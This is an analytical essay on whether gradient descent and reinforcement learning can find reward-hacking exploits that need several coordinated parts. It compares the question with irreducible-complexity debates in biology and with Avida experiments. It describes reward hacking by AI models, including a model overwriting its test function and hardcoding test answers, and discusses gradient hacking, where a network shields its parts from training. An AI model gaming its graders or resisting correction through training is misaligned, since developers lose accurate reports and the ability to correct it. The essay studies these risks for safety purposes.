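# Whether gradient descent can find exploits that lack a gradually improving path

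## What gradient descent can and cannot follow

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, including today's language models. A network's weights are a large set of numbers that determine its output for each input. At each step, training changes all the weights slightly in the direction that most improves the network's score on some objective. Designers choose the objective as a stand-in for what they want, but it usually doesn't capture that fully. An exploit, or loophole, is behavior that scores well on the objective without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers call learning or using exploits reward hacking.

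Some exploits are easy to fall into. If a grader slightly favors longer answers, a model can drift toward length a few words at a time. Other exploits seem to need several parts in place before they earn anything, and it is less clear that gradient descent could find them. The case for thinking it could not resembles an old objection to evolution, that natural selection cannot build an organ whose parts are useless until all of them are present. It runs as follows:

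1. Each training update is local: it moves the weights a short distance from where they stand.
2. The direction of the update depends only on improvements that show up under tiny changes to the weights.
3. Some exploits pay only when complete, so tiny changes toward them improve nothing.
4. Training will therefore not reach those exploits.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might perform well in training as a means to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the objection that gradient descent can't jump straight to whichever goal would earn the most reward. It has to get there through tiny changes that each increase reward, and for some goals no such sequence may exist. Carlsmith thought the objection fairly strong but did not rule out that such a sequence would exist in a network with enough weights.

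Even if the premises are true, they do not quite imply the conclusion, because they do not rule out that updates made for other reasons could move the weights to a point where the exploit begins to increase reward. The premises also need a closer look, starting with what an update is.

### Loss, gradient and learning rate

The loss is the number that training lowers, for example the average error of a network's predictions. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and receives scores, the counterpart is the reward, which training raises. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved by a tiny amount. With $w$ for the weights and $L$ for the loss, one update is

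$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $\nabla L(w)$ is the gradient and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a sample of the data at each step.

*Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, proves the guarantee that the argument relies on. If the slope of the loss never changes faster than some rate $K$, then any learning rate below $2/K$ lowers the loss at every step, except where the gradient is exactly zero. So with small enough steps, training follows an improving path, meaning a sequence of small weight changes that each lower the loss.

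Learning rates used in practice are often too large for the guarantee to hold. The same chapter runs gradient descent on a curve with two valleys, one deep and narrow, the other shallower and wider. From the same starting point, a learning rate of 0.5 leads into the deep valley, while a learning rate of 2 carries the weight past it and into the shallow one. Neural networks commonly train close to the limit of stability, where the loss rises on some steps but falls over time, so small rises in the loss need not stop training.

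This weakens the premise about locality but not the one about direction. The AI safety company Conjecture points out in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* that the gradient measures only infinitesimal sensitivities, whatever the step size, so a giant cliff right beside the current weights doesn't affect it. A large reward just out of reach doesn't affect it either. A big step may land on the far side of a bad region, but only by accident.

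### Barriers and plateaus

Exploits that are rewarded only when complete can have quite different landscapes. For example, a toy exploit might depend on two weights, $a$ and $b$, each ranging from 0 to 1. Both start at or near 0, and the exploit is complete when both equal 1.

Suppose the reward is $3ab - a - b$. The complete exploit, with both weights at 1, gives a reward of 1, but raising either weight alone from 0 to 1 lowers the reward by 1. If both weights rise together, the reward falls to $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ when they reach one third and returns to zero only when they reach two thirds. Every other route to the exploit drops at least as far. This is a barrier, a region of higher loss (here, lower reward) that every route from one solution to another must cross. At the start the gradient points away from the exploit, so longer training keeps the weights where they are.

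Without the penalties, the reward is $ab$. The exploit still needs both weights, since either one alone earns nothing. When both weights are exactly zero, the gradient is zero too. But if both start at 0.001, the reward has a slope of 0.001 in each, pointing toward the exploit, and the slope grows as the weights grow. With a learning rate of 0.01, both weights reach 1 after about 700 steps. A coordinated change, meaning a change to several weights that helps only if all of them change together, can therefore have an improving path. Points like this exact zero are not much of a problem in practice. Dive into Deep Learning cites a proof that gradient descent from a random start escapes them with probability one.

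The slow beginning of that climb is a plateau, a region where the loss hardly changes and the gradient gives little direction. Training can cross a plateau that has a slight slope. In one of the textbook's examples, the slope at the start is about 0.0013, and a single weight needs 370 steps to move from 4 to 2. But if the toy reward stays at zero until both weights exceed 0.9, the slope at the start is exactly zero and the gradient contains no information about the exploit. Longer training then doesn't help unless noise or some other pressure moves the weights.

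### Reward can only strengthen what a model tries

Reinforcement learning adds an obstacle of its own. Here the model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training samples attempts from the policy, known as rollouts, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the basic policy gradient in a form equivalent to

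$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $x$ the task, $y$ an answer, $R(y)$ its reward and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives it. Training samples an answer, finds the direction in the weights that would make it more likely, and moves the weights that way in proportion to the reward. In the sum on the right, each answer's contribution is multiplied by its probability, so an answer with probability near zero contributes almost nothing, even if its reward is large.

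In the simplest case, a model has one weight and two possible answers, an exploit that earns a reward of 1 and an honest failure that earns 0. If a sigmoid function converts the weight into the exploit's probability $p$, the slope of the average reward is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 when the model exploits half the time, about 0.001 when it does so once in a thousand attempts, and about a millionth at one in a million. The average slope is small because the exploit is rarely sampled. A single rollout that contains it still pushes the weight at nearly full strength, while a batch without one gives no push, so a lucky sample early in training can matter a lot.

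Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. If all of them fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both successes and failures as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a rollout succeeds. This is roughly $Gp$ when $p$ is small. For groups of eight, the chance is 99% when $p$ is one half, 0.8% when $p$ is one in a thousand, and eight in a million when $p$ is one in a million. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls tasks with a success rate near zero a "dead zone"; at exactly zero, no amount of sampling helps. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four methods, including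 GRPO, under which a task without a single correct rollout contributes no gradient.

More sampling would only partly solve the problem. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a task shrinks toward zero as the rewards of the model's answers become more alike, even when those rewards are far below the best possible. The theorem concerns the exact average, without sampling error, and in their controlled experiments learning was still very slow after they had removed insufficient exploration as a cause. A behavior that the model almost never produces is therefore hard to learn both because the expected gradient is close to zero and because the behavior must first be sampled. Similarly, it is hard to train a policy away from an outcome it has settled on. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*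 (2026) proves that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the total probability of all other outcomes.

But training can reinforce an exploit that the model rarely produces at first. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, coding tasks in which it could overwrite the function that tested its code. Before training, the model exploited this or tried to in 0.09% of attempts, about one in 1,100. After about 80 to 100 training steps, it was reward hacking in every observed run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) make a rough forecast by multiplying the rate at which a model produces a loophole by the chance that the grader accepts it, a product they call exposure.

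A model can also start producing a behavior for reasons unrelated to its reward. Razin and colleagues found that on some datasets, after a short phase of training on example answers for as little as 1% of the tasks, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after examples for every task. Xia and colleagues add hints to tasks that a model always fails, so that some attempts succeed and training has a gradient again. Both groups wanted to improve honest performance, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that aim, so an example or hint that happened to reveal an exploit should work in the same way.

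### A long plan may need only a small change in the weights

An exploit can take many steps to carry out without requiring training to make as many coordinated weight changes at once. For example, a model might find the grader's files, read them, work out which checks matter, and write something that satisfies them. If it can already do each step, training may only need to make it more likely to begin.

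Morris and colleagues offer evidence that a very small change to a model can be enough to improve its performance. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model with seven billion weights on school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes in total). Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. A table in the paper that takes its baseline from earlier work puts the untrained model at 88%, so the true gain on this test may be smaller. On a harder set of problems, the same table shows a rise from 65% to 75%. Each of the 13 numbers shifts many weights together along directions that stay fixed throughout training, so the numbers can hardly have stored much new mathematics. Training seems to have brought out what the model could already do, and Morris and colleagues mention that this family of models may have met similar problems earlier in its training.

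The length of a plan still matters for sampling, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Ten steps occur together about once in a thousand attempts if each has probability one half, and once in ten billion if each has probability one tenth. A plan is much more likely to be completed if its first step makes the others likely. For example, a model that has written down a plan to deceive the grader may carry out the remaining nine steps almost every time, so the full plan occurs about as often as the first step. When a complete run succeeds, the policy gradient reinforces all its steps at once, since the logarithm of the product is a sum with one term per step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many implementations treat the entire answer as a single action.

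Conversely, a behavior that takes only one step can require a large coordinated change in the weights. Answering a question with a single digit is one step, but the answer may depend on a calculation that the network cannot yet do.

### What part of an exploit earns

A common exploit in programming tasks shows how much depends on the grader. Suppose a model is asked to write a program that sorts any list, and the grader runs it on ten test lists. The program can pass by recognizing each test list and printing a stored answer instead of sorting. Thaman (2026) calls this special-casing in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* and includes partial solutions that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, models also hardcoded answers to test cases.

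Graders may pay for each test passed or only for a perfect score. Together AI chose the strict rule for its coding model DeepCoder, which, as The Decoder reported in *Deepcoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, got positive feedback only for code that passed all its tests. The same behavior earns different amounts under the two rules:

| What the model writes | Average reward, paid per test | Average reward, all tests or nothing |
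|---|---|---|
| Stored answers for three tests | 0.3 | 0 |
| Honest code that passes seven tests | 0.7 | 0 |
| The same honest code plus three stored answers | 1 | 1 |
| Stored answers for all ten tests | 1 | 1 |
| Stored answers for all ten in 1% of attempts, a useless program otherwise | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the grader rewards each passed test, every stored answer raises the reward, so gradient descent has a gradual path to follow. Under the strict rule, which requires passing all ten tests, three stored answers earn the full reward only if the model can already pass the other seven honestly. Otherwise they earn nothing. The choice of rule also affects honest learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends "a reward with a range" for tasks on which all attempts would otherwise get the same score, but a grader that follows this advice will also reward partial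 exploits.

The last row of the table most weakens the premise that some exploits earn reward only when complete. Training raises the average reward over everything the policy might do, and that average rises steadily as the share of exploiting attempts grows from 1% to 2% to 50%. A policy that exploits occasionally can therefore improve gradually by exploiting more often, even if each attempt either works fully or fails. In reinforcement learning, the need for a complete exploit is an obstacle mainly when the model never produces one, or produces one so rarely that training ends before the exploit is reinforced.

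Whether gradient descent finds a particular exploit depends on three things. The first is whether training rewards partial versions of it, either incomplete ones or ones the model uses only occasionally. If it doesn't, the second is whether there is any signal at the starting point, such as a slight slope in the loss or a rare success among the rollouts. The third is whether the model can reach the exploit another way, through examples, hints, or abilities it learned for another purpose.

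## Irreducible complexity in biology and the evolution of digital organisms

Biologists considered this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that if a complex organ existed that "numerous, successive, slight modifications" could not have formed, his theory "would absolutely break down." He added that he knew of no such case. Showing that an organ needs all its parts today does not prove that it couldn't have formed gradually, because earlier versions of the organ may have worked differently.

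The geneticist Hermann Muller explained in 1918 why gradual evolution should produce organs that need all their parts. In a passage reproduced on the website TalkOrigins, he wrote that many features that were at first "merely an asset finally became necessary", because other features had since changed and come to depend on them. He expected a large share of mutations to be lethal for this reason, since a slight change to one part is likely to upset the whole. In 1939 he added that later mutations survive only if they work with the genes already present, so some will depend on genes that arrived earlier.

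### Behe's argument and why it fails

In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), the biochemist Michael Behe called a system irreducibly complex if it consists of "several well-matched, interacting parts that contribute to the basic function" and stops working when any one of them is removed. His example was a mousetrap, which catches nothing without its spring, platform or bar. He argued that blood clotting and the flagellum, the rotating tail with which many bacteria swim, are also irreducibly complex. Since natural selection can only favor systems that already work, and a precursor that lacks a part doesn't work, Behe inferred that selection could not have built these systems by gradually improving them. He concluded that an intelligent agent had designed them.

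Biologists reject that conclusion. In 2005, a federal judge ruling on a Pennsylvania school district's intelligent design policy found that peer-reviewed research had refuted Behe's claim and that the scientific community at large had rejected it. The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr accepted that some biochemical systems fit Behe's definition, but he thought Behe was wrong to infer that parts which are all necessary now must all have been there from the beginning.

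*Darwin v. Intelligent Design (Again)*, Orr's 1996 review of the book, describes how such a system can arise gradually. Part A does some job, perhaps badly. Part B is then added and improves the result, though A still works without it. Later A changes in a way that relies on B, and now neither works without the other. Every step was an improvement, yet the finished system is irreducibly complex. Lungs, for example, at first only helped animals explore dry land, but they became essential once those animals' descendants had fully adapted to living there. Orr compares this to programming, where someone can improve a working program one line at a time until it needs every line.

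An irreducibly complex system can also evolve by losing parts. TalkOrigins gives the example of a crude bridge made of three stones. Someone lays a flat stone across the top and then removes the middle stone. The bridge now needs all three remaining stones, but it worked at every step. The middle stone served as scaffolding, and anyone who considered only adding parts would miss this route. The flat stone need not have improved the bridge when it was added. Similarly, a neutral mutation, one that neither helps nor harms, can spread through a population by chance and become necessary later.

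Parts can also change their function. Cells sometimes copy a gene by mistake, and the spare copy can then take on a new job while the original does the old one. Myoglobin, which carries oxygen in muscles, and hemoglobin, which carries it in blood, are related through such a duplication, and humans now need both. But Orr doubted that evolution often recruits a whole set of ready-made parts for a new use, so he did not think such recruitment could be a general answer to Behe.

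Behe (2001), in *Reply to My Critics*, conceded that Orr had found an ambiguity. He had meant only systems that need several parts because of how they do their job, and he added the word "necessarily" to his definition. He argued that a flagellum needs at least a paddle, a rotor and a motor, so no single part could ever have swum badly by itself. The amendment excludes Orr's cases, but it doesn't rule out that the parts of a flagellum did other jobs first. Behe also conceded a more basic weakness, that his definition concerns removing a part from a finished system, while natural selection has to bring the parts together. A definition he had proposed in 2000 comes closer to addressing whether selection could do this, because it counts the necessary steps on an evolutionary path that selection does not favor.

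The same distinction applies to exploits. Researchers might find that an exploit in a trained model stops working when they disable any one of its components. This would show that the finished exploit needs every component, but not whether training had a gradually improving path to it.

### Evolving a complex function in a computer

Biologists can rarely observe every step by which a complex feature evolved. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues avoided this problem in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) by studying digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. In their software, Avida, an organism's genome is a circular sequence of instructions of 26 possible types. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 that let it copy itself efficiently and 35 that did nothing. Each population began with 3,600 copies of this ancestor. Copying errors caused mutations,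 at first about one for every four or five offspring.

An organism could run faster, and so reproduce faster, by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The only logic operation in the instruction set was NAND, so organisms had to build every other function from it. Performing a function multiplied an organism's speed by $2^n$, where $n$ is the minimum number of NAND operations the function requires. The simplest functions doubled the speed. The hardest, EQU, checks at each position whether two strings have the same bit. It requires five NAND operations and multiplied the speed by 32. The shortest EQU program that the researchers wrote themselves had 19 instructions.

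An organism got no credit for a function if even one of the 32 output bits was wrong, and no single mutation to the ancestor could produce even the simplest function. Still, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU within about 16,000 generations. The researchers then repeated the experiment with fewer rewards.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
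| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered every way of removing the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. No single function or pair of functions was therefore essential, and the drop from 46% to 34% may be due to chance. But EQU never evolved when none of the simpler functions was rewarded, even though these populations tested more genotypes. Their genomes tended to be smaller and copied faster, so they tested about 21 million genotypes on average, compared with 12 million when all nine functions were rewarded. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the roughly $10^{70}$ possible genomes of the ancestor's length.

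Zero successes in 50 populations does not prove that EQU can't evolve without stepping stones. If the true chance were 5% per population, 50 failures in a row would still happen about 8% of the time. A much larger or longer experiment might succeed. But complex features evolved readily when simpler ones were rewarded, and never evolved in the control without those rewards. That difference, shown in the first and last rows of the table, is far too large to be chance.

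Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. The intermediates were different functions, rewarded in their own right, that happened to contain parts EQU could reuse, rather than weak versions of EQU. An exploit with no rewarded partial version could likewise draw on abilities that training rewarded for other reasons.

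The researchers traced one successful lineage, counting a step each time an offspring differed genetically from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful mutations reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these came at step 110 and destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two individuals ever had that genotype. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, which showed that EQU depended on it in that genome. In five of the 23 successful populations, a harmful mutation came just before the one that produced EQU, and in three of those five EQU depended on the harmful mutation.

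The first organism in this lineage to perform EQU was irreducibly complex by Behe's original definition. It had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed EQU. Yet the last step had changed only one instruction, with the others already in place, and 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The lineage also meets Behe's path-based definition, since step 110 was necessary and selection worked against it.

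### The eye

The eye can evolve gradually because even a partial eye is useful, although it is the standard example of an organ that seems impossible to evolve this way. Darwin admitted that the process is hard to imagine. A flat patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal tell light from dark. If the patch sinks into a pit, the rim shades some of the cells, so the animal can begin to tell where the light comes from. A narrower opening gives a sharper image, and a lens makes it brighter and sharper still.

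Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated how long an eye might take to evolve through small improvements. They started from a layer of receptor cells between a protective layer and a layer of pigment cells. In each generation, a length, a width or the density of a protein could change by 0.005%, and the model kept changes that improved the image. The changes compounded to a factor of about 80 million and produced a camera-type eye in about 364,000 generations, which would take as many years at one generation a year.

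Nilsson and Pelger's model of eye evolution is theoretical, as *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out, although it is sometimes called a simulation. No population mutated or competed in it. Nilsson and Pelger assumed that selection constantly favored sharper vision and calculated how fast the eye would then change. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* supports their estimate in a preliminary analysis but says the model may be limited because it covers only the eye's geometry. The model doesn't explain where the light-sensitive cells came from, which is the question Behe pressed, or how a brain came to use the image.

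The eye shows that people can fail to imagine a gradually improving path where one exists, and Carlsmith uses the example to make the same point about the goals of AI systems. Being unable to think of a gradual path to an exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But the eye has a gradual path because sharpness comes in degrees and each degree is useful. A grader that rewards only a perfect score provides no such path, unless the model can exploit it some of the time.

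### Crossing a fitness valley

Some beneficial combinations of mutations lack an improving path. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which a population climbs toward a nearby peak. To reach a higher peak, at least part of the population has to cross a valley of lower fitness. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* describes the simplest case, which the geneticist Motoo Kimura first studied. Two mutations each lower fitness alone but do no harm together, as might happen when two building blocks of a protein have to fit each other.

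The whole population need not pass through the valley. A few individuals may carry the harmful first mutation, and one of their descendants may acquire the second before the lineage dies out. Biologists call this stochastic tunneling. A rough calculation gives an idea of how often it happens. Suppose a population has $N$ members, each mutation occurs with probability $u$ per birth, and the first one lowers fitness by a fraction $\delta$. About $Nu$ new carriers then appear in each generation, and each founds a lineage that has on average $1/\delta$ members in total before it dies out. Double mutants therefore appear at a rate of about

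$$Nu \times \frac{1}{\delta} \times u = \frac{Nu^2}{\delta}$$

per generation. With a million individuals, a mutation rate of one in a million and a cost of 1%, one double mutant appears about every 10,000 generations. If the cost is 50%, the wait is 500,000 generations. Every additional harmful step multiplies the wait by $\delta/u$, which is 10,000 in the milder case. Many double mutants will also die out by chance, even if they are fitter than their rivals.

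The same formula helps explain why some lineages of digital organisms crossed a fitness valley one step wide. Their populations were small, but any particular substitution happened about once in 10,000 copies of an instruction. A specific pair of substitutions, the first of which halves fitness, should therefore appear about once in a full run. If two such harmful steps had to come first, the combination would appear about once in 4,000 runs, so the lineages' success doesn't suggest that they could have crossed a much wider valley.

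*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* compares crossing a fitness valley with taking an immediately beneficial mutation. How often populations cross depends on the number and depth of the valleys, the gain at the far side, and which uphill mutations are available. In the simulations of *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, differences in fitness between genetically identical individuals made crossing more likely. *Genomic epidemiological models describe pathogen evolution across fitness valleys* notes that the chance of reaching one specific genotype is exponentially smaller in systems with many more possible gene variants.

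Some fitness valleys may be too deep for any realistic population to cross. Behe quotes the biologist Barry Hall, whose evidence on an enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli* suggested that either only certain amino acids work at two positions in the enzyme, or the alternatives lie across a valley that the bacteria have not crossed in two billion years.

### How far gradient descent resembles evolution

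Mathematically, evolution and gradient descent are closer than they may seem, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant has treated evolution formally as a kind of learning. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that Lande's equation, a standard formula for how selection changes a population, has the form of gradient ascent:

$$\Delta \bar z = G\,\nabla \ln \bar W.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the list of average traits, $\bar W$ is the average fitness and $G$ describes the heritable variation in the traits. The average traits change because fitter individuals leave more offspring, without anything in nature computing this gradient.

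Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a related result for neural networks. Their procedure mutates a network by adding a small random number to every weight. It keeps the mutation if the loss doesn't rise, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that shrinks as the rise in loss grows. In the limit of very small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise, even with a single network instead of a population. The equivalent learning rate is $\beta\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of a mutation and $\beta$ sets how strictly the procedure rejects mutations that raise the loss.

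Evolution by very small mutations therefore has much the same difficulty with distant rewards as gradient descent. But Whitelam and colleagues proved the equivalence only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations, although it held approximately for larger ones in their numerical tests. The equivalence also does not extend to more elaborate schemes such as populations of networks that exchange information. The comparison is weakest when mutations are large or a population is spread out.

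A population occupies many points in the landscape at once, while gradient descent has a single set of weights, which mostly hinders training. When two digital organisms lost more than half their fitness at step 110, the rest of their population carried on as before. A single network has no other members to fall back on after such a loss. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) likewise describes parallel search as an advantage of populations where single-point methods might get stuck.

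A population can also find rewards that have no local slope. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes methods that try many random variations around a central set of weights and then move the center toward the better ones. The average reward over these variations changes smoothly even where the reward itself jumps, so the center has a gradient to follow. For example, the toy exploit gives no reward until two weights both exceed 0.9, so gradient descent has no slope to follow when both start at zero. If the weights in a population are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one member in 800 already has both above 0.9, and selection can favor those members. This advantage disappears quickly as the exploit requires more weights. With 20, only about one member in $10^{29}$ has them all above 0.9. The advantage also disappears if the population is too uniform.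 *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a search with a small spread goes to the nearest peak.

Training has partial substitutes for a population, one of which is noise. According to *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), noise dominates the updates where the gradient is flat, and the way a single set of weights wanders over time then resembles how a population explores. In reinforcement learning, another substitute is the variety among a policy's rollouts. But these rollouts differ in behavior while sharing the same weights, so their variety helps only if those weights can already produce the exploit.

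Gradient descent has a large advantage over random mutation because it computes the direction of each change. When a random mutation changes $n$ weights, typically only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length lies along the gradient. For a network with a billion weights, that is about one part in 30,000. The gradient gives the best local direction for all the weights together, so a coordinated change with even a slight slope toward it is much easier for gradient descent than for random mutation.

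But a gradient contains no information about larger jumps, whereas every mutation tests one. The mutations that first produced EQU included insertions, deletions and a small duplication, and each took full effect at once. Sexual reproduction allows even larger jumps, because it can combine parts that evolved in separate lineages. *genes did misalignment first*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this recombination the biggest difference between evolution and gradient descent. Ordinary training of a single network has no equivalent, but the digital organisms also evolved EQU without it, since they reproduced asexually. Lenski and colleagues suggest that asexual reproduction may even have helped in some cases, because it keeps together mutations that are harmful separately but useful in combination.

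Organisms also live in environments that change. A trait that is harmful in one climate may be useful in the next, so a change of environment can create a gradually improving path where there was none. This usually can't happen within one stage of training, because the objective stays the same. However, developers train language models in several stages, first to predict text and later to earn rewards. Training to predict text favors a very wide range of abilities, much as Avida rewarded simpler functions, and an exploit can reuse those abilities. A network that started from random weights and earned reward only for a complete exploit would be more like the 50 populations that were rewarded only for EQU.

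Changing the grader during reinforcement learning can also create a gradual path to an exploit. In the sorting task, a model could accumulate all ten stored answers while the grader gives reward for each test passed, and it would still earn the full reward if the developers then switched to the strict rule.

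## Two parts of a network that must change together

Gradient descent may cope better than evolution with parts that must change together, because it changes all the weights at every step. In 2021, AI safety researchers debated a thought experiment about this difference. In it, a network contains two identical copies of a component, and another part compares their outputs. The network works normally if the outputs match and produces nonsense if they differ. The question was whether training would leave both copies as they are.

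When a network has two copies of a part that must change together, gradient descent can change both at once. Random mutation would usually get stuck unless the mutations were very small, because a mutation that changes only one copy ruins the network, and one that changes both equally is very unlikely.

### A penalty for changing one weight alone

A loss with two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show this:

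$$L = 10(a-b)^2 - (a+b).$$

Both weights start at 0, where the loss is 0. The first term penalizes any difference between them, and the second rewards raising them. Raising either weight alone by 1 increases the loss by $10 - 1 = 9$. Raising both by 1 lowers the loss by 2. Someone who tested one weight at a time, in steps of 1, would conclude that no improvement was possible.

The two entries of the gradient are

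$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 20(a-b) - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -20(a-b) - 1.$$

Both weights start at $-1$, so each update raises them by the same amount, which keeps them equal and the penalty at zero. The penalty doesn't affect the gradient at the start because it grows with the square of the difference between the weights. Raising $a$ alone by 0.01 gains 0.01 and adds only 0.001 to the penalty. Having to change both weights together is therefore not an obstacle in itself.

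A strict matching requirement can still slow training down. In practice the weights will differ slightly, and each update multiplies the difference by $1 - 40\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The difference grows if the learning rate is above 0.05. Below that limit, raising both weights by 1 takes more than 20 steps. If the penalty were 1,000 times steeper, it would take more than 20,000. Training would also have to take small steps if the two weights had to follow a curve instead of a straight line. An improving path exists in all these cases, but training may end before the weights get far along it.

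### When neither part matters alone

The researchers also disagreed about a different case, where changing either part alone doesn't affect the loss. In the comments on *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021), one participant argued that redundancy could protect parts of a network this way. If either of two parts is enough to produce some behavior, changing only one has no effect, so the gradient for both should be close to zero. Another replied that gradient descent changes many weights at once, so robustness to single changes guarantees little.

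For a small change to two weights, the effect on the loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\Delta a + \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\,\Delta b.$$

If both derivatives are zero, gradient descent does not move either weight, even though it can move both at once. Changing both weights together could still increase the reward, because the formula leaves out effects that grow with the square of the change or faster. For example, the toy reward $ab$ has a zero gradient when both weights are zero, but raising both to 0.1 increases the reward from 0 to 0.01.

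Whether gradient descent can change redundant parts depends on how the network combines them. If the unwanted behavior is as strong as the larger of the two parts' outputs, training weakens the stronger part until it is weaker than the other, then alternates between them, so removing both takes about twice as long as removing one. But if both outputs are so far above a threshold that small changes to them have no effect, the gradient is zero and both parts stay until something else changes them.

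The same discussion contains a short proof that a network cannot protect two copies for every output they might agree on without making them useless. Let $C(x, y)$ be the function that combines the copies' outputs. Protecting both copies whenever they agree requires both partial derivatives of $C$ to be zero wherever $x = y$. Define $g(x) = C(x, x)$, the result when both copies output $x$. By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is the sum of the two partial derivatives, so it is zero everywhere and $g$ is constant. The network's output is therefore the same whatever value the copies agree on.

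The proof assumes that $C$ is smooth except at a countable number of points, so it doesn't cover taking the larger of two outputs, which has a kink wherever they are equal. That rule doesn't protect the parts either. The participant who had proposed redundancy also objected that the two parts could act in different places, so no single function has to combine them. This objection seems right. Redundancy can leave the gradient near zero at particular weights, even if it can't do so everywhere.

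### Parts whose effects multiply

Coordination becomes expensive when each part's usefulness depends on all the others already working. Suppose the loss is

$$L = (1 - w_1 w_2 \cdots w_k)^2,$$

and all $k$ weights start at a small positive value $\varepsilon$. The loss reaches zero when the product is 1, and a single weight near zero spoils the whole product. The calculation is simplest if training is continuous, so that each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. One ordinary step with learning rate $\eta$ then covers $\eta$ units of time.

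The gradient for one weight contains the product of all the others:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = 2\,(1 - w_1 \cdots w_k)\prod_{j \neq i} w_j.$$

Weights that start equal stay equal, so a single equation describes them all. While they are small, the factor in brackets is almost 1:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2(1 - w^k)\,w^{k-1} \approx 2w^{k-1}.$$

With two weights, the growth rate is proportional to $w$. The weights grow exponentially and need about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ units of time, which is roughly 2 if they start at 0.01. With more than two, dividing both sides by $w^{k-1}$ and integrating from $\varepsilon$ to $w$ gives

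$$2t = \frac{\varepsilon^{-(k-2)} - w^{-(k-2)}}{k-2}.$$

Once $w$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$, the second term in the numerator is negligible, and the waiting time is about

$$t \approx \frac{\varepsilon^{-(k-2)}}{2(k-2)}.$$

| Number of weights | Waiting time, starting at 0.01 | Waiting time, starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 50 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 5 | 170,000 | 170 |

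At a learning rate of 0.1, five weights that start at 0.01 need about 1.7 million steps. After 99.9% of those steps, each weight has reached 0.1 and the loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.99998. An observer would probably conclude that training had stalled for good, although every step lowers the loss.

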